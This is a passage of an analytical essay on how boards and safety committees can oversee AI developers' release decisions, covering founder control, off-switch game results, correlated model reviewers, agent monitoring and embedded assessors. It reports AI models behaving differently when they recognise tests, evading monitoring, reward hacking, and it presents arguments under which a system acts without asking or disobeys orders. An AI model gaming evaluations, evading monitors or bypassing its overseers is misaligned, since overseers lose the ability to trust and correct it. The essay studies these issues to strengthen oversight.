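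Musk has even firmer control of SpaceX. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reports that he has about 85 per cent of the votes, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each. Only the holders of those shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of pension funds pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

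SpaceX also does not need a majority of independent directors, because stock-exchange rules exempt companies that one shareholder or group controls. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) complained that Musk's extra votes have no expiry date. It recommends that such voting rights end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. In early 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla, which was "not so much that I can’t be overturned", but he has more than three times that share at SpaceX.

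Alphabet differs from both companies because the people who control it do not manage it. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes, while Pichai, the chief executive, has very few. Directors who lost confidence in Pichai could replace him if Page and Brin agreed. But if Page and Brin wanted a model released quickly, directors who objected would have no more power to prevent it than Meta's directors would.

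Anthropic also counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, Amodei could lose a shareholder vote, because he needs three other founders to win one. Even with their support, he cannot choose the Trust's directors.

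A chief executive whom shareholders cannot dismiss can sometimes be more cautious, because missing a launch date does not put the job at risk. In September 2026 Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. Nobody has reported that Meta's directors ordered the delay, and they could hardly have enforced it against his wishes. If he had wanted to release the model, they could have protested or resigned. The delay is a real case of restraint, but it only shows what Zuckerberg thought of one model.

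A court could still overrule an executive whom no director can remove. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks orders against all five companies and alleges that they have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm. An injunction would bind Musk and Zuckerberg regardless of their share of the votes.

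### Two advisory boards

Some companies have asked outsiders for advice without giving them any power. On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Google had created the council and could have dissolved it just as easily for giving unwelcome advice.

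Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted much longer. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers.

Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members urged Axon to hold back, but on 2 June its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools. This plan was much broader than the trial the board had rejected. On 5 June, with resignations coming, Smith paused the project, and the next day nine members announced that they were leaving.

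The vote did not stop Smith, but the resignations and public criticism probably did. However, the nine members could resign only once, and their departure left Axon without the people most willing to object. The threat of resignation also works only if the company cares about its reputation. Axon sells to police forces, which answer to the public, so it had more to fear from a scandal than many companies would.

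### Has anyone refused a release that the chief executive wanted?

There is no public record of a board or safety committee overruling the chief executive at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest among the AI developers, but Kolter testified that its two requests for a delay met no pushback, so they do not show what would happen if Altman objected. At Axon, a majority of the board refused to back the chief executive's plan. He objected and went ahead, which he could do because the board's role was only to advise him.

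Nobody has yet seen one of these structures stop a chief executive who was determined to go ahead. This is weak evidence that the structures fail, because an executive who expects a refusal may drop a plan before anyone votes on it, and Anthropic's veto on marginal risk was less than a year old in late 2026.

Most of the records that could settle the question are private, including the minutes of Anthropic's board and the Trust, the papers of Google DeepMind's safety councils, and any briefings Meta's and SpaceX's directors received before each launch. Outsiders can read Anthropic's reasons for going ahead in its Risk Reports, which it publishes with some passages removed, but they cannot see whether a trustee asked for another test and did not get it.

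American securities rules require a listed company to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a dispute about how the company is run. Anthropic became subject to this rule by selling shares to the public, as Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX had before it. The rule does not cover the Trust's members.

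## How does relying on a learned system differ from relying on a human manager?

In a release decision, a learned system may be either the model whose safety the company is judging or a tool that helps people judge it, for instance by grading test results or summarising thousands of transcripts for the safety committee.

When the system is the model under review, the chief executive may not understand it either. Engineers who design a factory can explain to him how it works, but nobody wrote out a model's behaviour, so its developers learn what it will do mainly by testing it. In the release described at the start, nobody at the company knew whether the model would reach 60 per cent on the hacking test with better tools, so even an honest chief executive could have told the directors only what the tests had found.

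When a learned system advises the chief executive, directors may defer to it without realising. Suppose a model reads the transcripts and drafts "below threshold in all categories", and the chief executive copies this onto his slide. The directors think they are trusting him, but he has trusted the model, and no person has assessed the transcripts.

The six conditions for relying on an executive apply to a learned system too. It can meet some of them better than any person could, but it loses nothing if its advice is wrong.

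### What the adviser knows

A model could read every transcript in the release example, which no director would have time to do. It might find the two testers' doubts in the records, but it would miss anything they had only mentioned to each other over lunch. Reading more transcripts also doesn't make it an authority on how much risk the public should bear.

People also find it hard to tell where a system's knowledge stops. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem chosen because the AI model GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. On tasks that suited GPT-4, its users worked faster and produced better results, so they had good reason to trust it in general. GPT-4 is now very old, and current systems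 would probably solve that problem. But they still have limits, and their users may have even less practice at noticing them.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast afterward. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse.

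Every forecast was for the same share price, so the difference in accuracy may be partly luck. If the price had jumped, the optimists would have looked right. The increase in confidence does not depend on what the price did, and it is more worrying for a safety committee because directors who feel sure of their conclusion have less reason to ask for another test.

### Why a system might let people overrule it

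A chief executive's bias usually has visible sources, such as his shares in the company, which a prospectus lists. But training can give a learned system aims that its developers did not intend and that no document lists.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person switch it off. In its model, a robot's only goal is to benefit a human, but it is unsure whether the value to her of a plan it is considering is positive or negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait for her decision. She knows whether the plan is good for her, though she could not have written down all her preferences in advance.

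Suppose the robot puts a 97 per cent chance on the plan gaining 1 and a 3 per cent chance on it losing 20. Acting at once is worth 0.97 − 0.60, or 0.37 on average. Waiting is worth 0.97, because the human approves the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. In general, with E standing for an average over the robot's beliefs, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

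This is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan will turn out well or badly, and it falls to zero as the robot becomes certain.

Waiting for the human's decision can be better than acting even if she makes mistakes. If she approves 90 per cent of good plans and stops 60 per cent of bad ones, waiting is worth about 0.63, more than acting. But if she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only about 0.19, and the robot serves her better by ignoring her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

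If a human approves everything, waiting for her decision and acting without it are equally valuable, at 0.37 each, so any delay makes bypassing her the better choice. The same is true of a board that approves everything, since even a loyal executive gains nothing by consulting it and loses the time the meeting takes.

When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π(U) is the human's chance of approving a plan worth U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

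σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how quickly her chance of approval rises as the plan improves, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. If π′ averages zero or less, waiting is never the better choice. For a committee, π′ corresponds to whether approval varies with the evidence, which is what an outsider would most want to learn from its minutes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

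Designers cannot just make a system as uncertain as possible. In the model, a robot that is too uncertain waits readily but is less useful, and the loss from making it wait grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The game applies only partly to executives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human to a company and the robot to an employee, but point out that the robot has no interests of its own at the outset. Its aims go wrong only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation. A chief executive may be unsure what is best for the company while knowing exactly what is best for his shares, so uncertainty alone will not make him consult the board. The result applies to a learned system only if training has given it both the goal of serving people and real doubt about what that requires, and directors cannot establish either by asking the system.

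### When the directors know less than the system

The human in the original off-switch game knows everything she needs to know about the plan, but directors rarely do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) presents a version in which each side has information the other lacks.

In their example, a woman wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, with these results if the code runs:

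| Her computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she does best by approving only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average is 1.75. In the best arrangement, therefore, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though she reasons perfectly and they share the same aims.

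By the same logic, a chief executive who fully shared the board's aims could sometimes serve it best by acting without asking, especially when the worst possible outcome was mild. But this argument assumes that the aims are shared, which directors need to check. An executive or a system with different aims could use the same argument to justify not asking.

Full disclosure would solve the problem. If the assistant could tell the woman which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average result would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely have sole authority. Partial disclosure never lowers the average result, but informing the human somewhat better, or opening a narrow channel of communication, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often. Giving directors a one-page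 summary may therefore give them little more control, even if it improves some decisions.

### When a system overrides an order

An adviser that never disagrees is not much use, and human orders are sometimes mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a human who gives orders and a robot that chooses whether to follow them. The human knows what she values but makes mistakes, and the robot tries to work out her preferences from her orders.

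If a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, acting on its best estimate of her preferences is at least as good for her as obeying every order, and better when she makes mistakes. The gain comes entirely from the orders it disobeys, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than her own decisions.

The results change when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations where ten features of an action mattered to the person, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that also considered irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. For directors, the most dangerous adviser may be a learned system or chief executive that leaves out harm to strangers, because that adviser will be most confident that the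 board is too cautious when caution matters most.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect when the robot's model of a person's preferences is missing a feature. For a trial period, the robot follows every order but records whether it would have done so after estimating the person's preferences from that order alone. With one standard method of estimation, a robot with a complete model would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot often would not have, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying rather than act on its doubts about the person's judgement.

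A company could run a similar trial by having a system review releases alongside its staff for a year without influencing the decisions. Disagreements between the system and the staff would be worth investigating, whoever was right. Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now.

### What a contract leaves out

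A chief executive has reasons to tell the board that two testers are worried, even though his employment contract doesn't require it. The board could dismiss him for hiding their concerns, shareholders could sue, and he might be ashamed.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why a machine may lack such reasons. It compares the reward that trains a system to a contract, which can never cover every situation. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

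The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in her path, she walks around it, though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel guilty if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Law and custom fill the gaps in the worker's contract, but they don't affect the robot's reward unless its designers find a way to include them.

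The same goes for a system that advises a board. The company can retrain or withdraw it after bad advice, which may improve later advice but penalises nobody for the mistake. The penalty has to fall on a person, such as the executive who chose the system or the manager who vouched for its rating. Delaware's reliance defence is another reason to make a person responsible. A model is neither an officer nor an employee, so directors would have a stronger defence if an officer had checked its rating and signed off on it.

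A learned system has no career to protect, which can be an advantage when it reviews a manager's files, because the manager has a reason to hide his own mistakes. But training can produce a similar fault. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an old result in economics: when only some of a job's duties are easy to measure, rewarding those duties draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they spend too much time preparing pupils for tests. A reviewing system trained on whether executives accept its reports could likewise learn to write acceptable reports at the expense of accurate ones. The economists' remedy is to weaken the reward for the measurable duties, even though performance on them may suffer.

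Directors should look at which questions a system asks people before it acts, not only how often it asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that frequent asking could be a good sign, because a system whose aims differ from a human's loses more when the human intervenes. But a system could ask constantly about matters everyone agrees on and go ahead alone on the rest. The same is true of an executive who consults the board often, but only on minor matters.

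### A track record that can be rerun

The clearest advantage of learned systems over human managers is in building a track record. A company can freeze a copy of a system and run it on 1,000 old cases whose outcomes are known. If all 1,000 cases contain faults and the system misses 10 per cent of them, its true miss rate on similar cases is probably between 8 and 12 per cent. A chief executive who made five major release decisions a year would need 200 years to build a record of that length.

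The company can also change one fact and run the case again. For example, it could give the system the same test files twice, once with a note that the chief executive favours the launch. If the note improves the rating, the system is adjusting its advice to match the chief executive's view, like the subordinates in Prendergast's model. Nobody could try this on a human manager, who would remember the first version. The company could also change the hacking test score from 52 to 75 and see whether a frozen system still approves the launch, whereas it could only guess what a human committee would have done. Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations, although they only partly understand them.

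A learned system's track record applies only to the version that earned it. After an update, directors are in effect relying on a new adviser, even if the system keeps its name. Test cases also become less useful over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that evaluations meant to challenge models for years had become saturated within months, which makes it hard to distinguish a good model from a better one.

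A more serious problem is that systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding important information from users. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more if it did not. They therefore could not rule out that the model improved partly because it recognised the tests.

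Suppose a system conceals mistakes in 10 per cent of ordinary cases but never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate of concealment will be 2 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 per cent. The board would see a fourfold improvement, though behaviour in ordinary use had not changed. Some systems can also evade monitoring, so a log that records no problems does not prove that none occurred.

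Executives also behave differently in front of the people evaluating them. Muilenburg gave Boeing's directors reassurances that the evidence did not justify, and a chief executive's conduct in a board meeting is poor evidence of how he behaves elsewhere. But his colleagues see him day to day for years, and some of them eventually describe what they saw, as Murati and Sutskever did about Altman. Few people have seen a new model in ordinary use before its release, so tests may provide most of the evidence about how it behaves.

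A learned system that behaves differently under test also has wider consequences than a manager who charms the directors. The manager's charm doesn't change the hacking scores, but the system distorts the evidence that the staff, the chief executive and the directors all share, and every copy in use may have the same hidden fault. But a company can replay real cases to a frozen system so that the test closely resembles ordinary work, while directors can't easily watch a chief executive without his knowing.

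### Five reviewers or one reviewer five times

If five people review a model's safeguards, each misses 10 per cent of faults, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose five copies of one AI model do the reviewing. Each also misses 10 per cent of faults, but in a fifth of cases they all share a single judgement, and in the rest their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five miss a fault is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.00001, or about one in 50. That is about 2,000 times the chance for five people whose mistakes are independent, even though each copy is as accurate as each person.

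| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss a fault |
|---|---|
| One person or one model | 1 in 10 |
| Two independent people | 1 in 100 |
| Five independent people | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two copies of a model | 1 in 36 |
| Five copies of a model | 1 in 50 |
| A hundred copies of a model | 1 in 50 |
| Four copies of a model and one independent person | 1 in 500 |

Two independent people do better than any number of copies of a learned system. Replacing one of the five copies with an independent person makes the group ten times as safe, whereas adding 95 more copies makes it almost no safer. "Five reviews found no fault" could describe either the five independent people or the five copies, so a committee should ask how the reviewers differ before asking how many there were.

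The comparison favours people because it treats directors as independent, which five directors who read the same slide are not. If they shared a judgement in a fifth of cases, their figures would match the model's. But people differ in training, experience and friendships, and a company can send them to look at different evidence. Copies of a model may make the same mistake even when they receive different files, because the fault is in the model. Models from separate developers may differ more, but they could still share errors if their training data overlapped.

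### Anthropic's ratings of its own automation

A learned system that gives advice can be the same model that is under review, or a closely related one. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for the index.

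Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In an index built from internal records such as Slack messages, Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5.

The figure matters to directors because it bears on the safety policy's threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic had applied partly by subjective judgement in February. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of human contribution, it could do so throughout the records and make the figure too high, while the opposite mistake would make it too low. Repeating the rating would not reveal either error. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic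 acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

Human ratings are not obviously better. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed people about their use of its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR kept these criticisms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

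METR also objected that research could speed up substantially well before AI had fully automated it, which a board watching only for AL5 would miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tracking both how much of the research AI performs and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace with it.

Anthropic could test its index by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings. Agreement would not prove both right, but a consistent gap would show that at least one was biased. METR, an outside evaluator, could publish its broad conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that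 could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Directors can presumably see the redacted evidence, but they would still have to interpret it.

### Checking the system afterwards

A company can record everything a system does and replay the record later, whereas it has records of only a fraction of an executive's conversations. But nobody can read the system's whole record. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automated monitor screened each action in advance and blocked one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month.

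A second automated system reviews the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 of the most important reach a person. People therefore see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, selected by software. They are in much the same position as directors who see only the slides the chief executive's office selects.

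Random checks by staff can find common faults that automated reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers consistently overlook a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of transcripts. Staff who read 200 transcripts a week, chosen at random from the full record, would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one example in the first week. If the fault occurs in one transcript in 10,000, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The company could look for rarer faults by planting known examples in the record and counting how many the automated reviewers catch, provided the planted cases are hard to tell from real ones.

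A committee that finds a serious fault also has to be able to stop using the system. Switching off a model is easier than dismissing a chief executive, since nobody has to lose a job and an earlier version may be available. But more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work now involves AI at least as a collaborator. If every version in use had the same fault and the board withdrew them all, much of the company's research would stop at once. The executives would probably argue for restoring the system as strongly as OpenAI's staff argued for restoring Altman.

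## What lets a committee rely on executives and still oversee them?

A safety committee can rely on the chief executive and still oversee them if it receives some evidence that hasn't passed through the executive's office, and if risky work waits until the committee has seen that evidence. A board can arrange much of this itself by hiring staff or changing its approval rules. It has less control over embedded assessors (outside evaluators who work inside a developer) because they depend on access that management grants.

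### A staff of its own

In the opening example, the advisory group, the chief executive and the directors all relied on the same test score, so their errors were not independent. Three or four people who worked only for the committee could give it a separate opinion. They would read the test records before each major release and write a one-page assessment to go with management's slide. Between releases they would follow the company's incident log, which part-time directors don't have time to do. If the committee had a budget, it could also pay for more tests when its staff and management disagreed.

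The benefit depends on the committee's staff doing their own reading. In the earlier calculation, adding a fully independent check to the biased executive gained 330 units. If the staff repeated management's conclusion half the time, the gain would be only about 42.

The evidence that having staff helps a committee oversee executives is indirect. OpenAI's committee had no known staff in the summer of 2026, when the company's agents were misbehaving in tests, but nobody can show that a committee with staff would have noticed the misbehavior. Former employees of the developer are the obvious recruits because they know where to look for problems, though some may own shares in the company or hope to return to it.

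The committee also needs funding. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* points out that all but two of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A committee that had to request its budget every year would therefore be asking mostly people who also answer for the company's results. A budget fixed for several years would be harder to cut after an awkward finding.

### A direct line from the testers

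A developer could let every tester add a paragraph to the committee's papers and bar managers from editing it. The two testers in the opening example would then have told the directors about their extra fortnight in their own words. Staff also need a named director they can call about problems that arise between releases, and a believable promise that nobody will punish them for calling.

A committee can rely on executives and still oversee them if directors have a way to check what the executives tell them. OpenAI's old board learned of the GPT-4 test in India only by chance, and Boeing's directors never saw the factory manager's warning. The anonymous reports that California requires may reach directors only once a quarter.

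Fear can quickly weaken a channel for staff to report problems to directors. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The directors have a 65 per cent chance of hearing about it. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, the directors' chance falls to 40 per cent. OpenAI denies that it dismissed three safety researchers for raising concerns, but their former colleagues may still be less willing to report problems if they believe it did.

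Staff also use a reporting line only to raise what already worries them, so the directors will not hear about an incident that the staff consider routine.

### Internal audit

Large companies in other industries look for blind spots with internal auditors, employees who report to the board instead of the chief executive. Jonas Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, proposes the same for AI developers. He uses a standard model with three lines of defence, in which the people who build and run a product manage its risks day to day, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

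Internal audit mainly helps directors check an executive's work after the fact. An auditor can ask whether staff ran the tests they promised, whether a slide matched the report behind it, and whether the monitoring software covered every test. The auditor can answer these questions without judging how dangerous the model is. The executive can still design new safeguards as he likes, so he has little reason to resent the questions.

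Schuett bases his case for auditors on established practice elsewhere, not on trials at AI developers. He acknowledges that auditors slow work down, can come to serve senior managers' interests and may fail to recognise a bad practice. Auditors also need records, and Boeing had none for its door plug.

### Making silence mean no

OpenAI's published framework lets a release go ahead if the committee says nothing. A board could reverse that default by forbidding any release until the committee has approved a safety case for it. If the committee's agenda were then too full to review a release, the release would wait instead of going ahead unreviewed.

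If the deadline arrives before the committee has read its papers, delay is usually the safer default. By the earlier figures, releasing a model that the biased executive recommends loses about 0.27 units on average, while releasing one that the unbiased executive recommends gains about 0.74. Refusing every unread proposal for good would therefore give up a large gain if the executive were unbiased. But if a month's wait loses only a twentieth of a safe model's value, or about 0.05 units, it is worth accepting to avoid the larger loss, provided somebody uses the month to read the papers.

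The approval is only as good as the argument it rests on. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways its developers align and control it or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
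- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

A director could ask for the evidence behind each claim even if she couldn't produce it herself. The statement "Below threshold in all categories" would not support any of the claims.

Management can still avoid such a rule by deciding when it applies. If only models above a danger threshold need a safety case, the model that scored 52 against a threshold of 60 would not have needed one. A rule limited to releases would also not cover harm during training or testing. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework applies its risk process to released models, but to internal use only in some cases.

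OpenAI has since proposed something similar for the whole industry. As InfoCom reported in December 2026, Altman and Brockman want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of ability. For the first level, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. A company's safety committee could enforce them internally without waiting for the rest of the industry.

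### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

The executive's own staff would still write the safety case, so directors also need an outsider to test it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which reported agreements covering four organisations.

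| Assessor | What it examines | Announced size and length | Announced limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions; restrictions on what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Not given | Not given |
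| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not given | Will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses the four claims about subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team can see relevant training code and data, read models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and send questions to versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

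METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with many transcripts and the company's safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each team member. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no fee.

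Outsiders with this access can find things that a company's own staff missed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system during a three-week pilot in July and August, and that OpenAI says it has fixed them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce have better terms because both can say publicly when restrictions affected their conclusions.

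### Is this employee-level access?

It is not, as Transluce's own announcement acknowledges. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation.

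Suppose the two worried testers from the opening example work in a group of 100, and the company approves 20 people for interviews. If the company chose the 20 at random, the assessors would have about a 36 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the testers. If managers chose the 20, the chance would depend on whether they wanted the assessors to hear about the fortnight. An assessor who could search Slack might find the testers' doubts without meeting either of them.

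Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim. The restriction protects readers from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence against it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Even full access would be of limited use to a team as small as the one the article describes in the earlier investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The three investigators spent only six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

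OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also noted that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. That assessment would cover how test results affect release decisions, and a safety committee would learn more from this than from almost anything in the pilot.

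The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A technical employee at OpenAI answered that the "part" was the entire training run of a frontier model (Elbadil, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*, 2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

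Both descriptions of the scope could be accurate. A whole training run is a lot of material, but Apollo could not use it to determine whether models had attempted subversion while employees were using them, which is one of the four claims it set out to test. The public knows about the disagreement because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work.

Anthropic pledged first but has moved more slowly on this point. 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, citing TechCrunch, reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on Anthropic's idea. Anthropic did let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research, though it redacted much of the evidence from the public version. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since published a second essay on pacing AI development, which describes steps Anthropic has taken on its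 own.

### Do the assessors answer to management or to directors?

If an assessor reports only to management, the board may get only the chief executive's summary of the findings, as it may with other sources. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. To influence those decisions, the findings have to reach someone who can stop the work.

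Transluce's terms come closest to letting a committee rely on executives and still oversee them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the dispute with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee may be able to help, because the 2025 agreements entitle the Foundation to call on the company's research and staff. If management refused Transluce a file, Kolter could ask for it himself.

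This route also avoids most of the argument over redaction. OpenAI has good reason to keep its training methods from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to its own directors. The committee can learn what Transluce finds in an internal-only model even though the public can't.

Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but directors shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's researchers. Those researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Zvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

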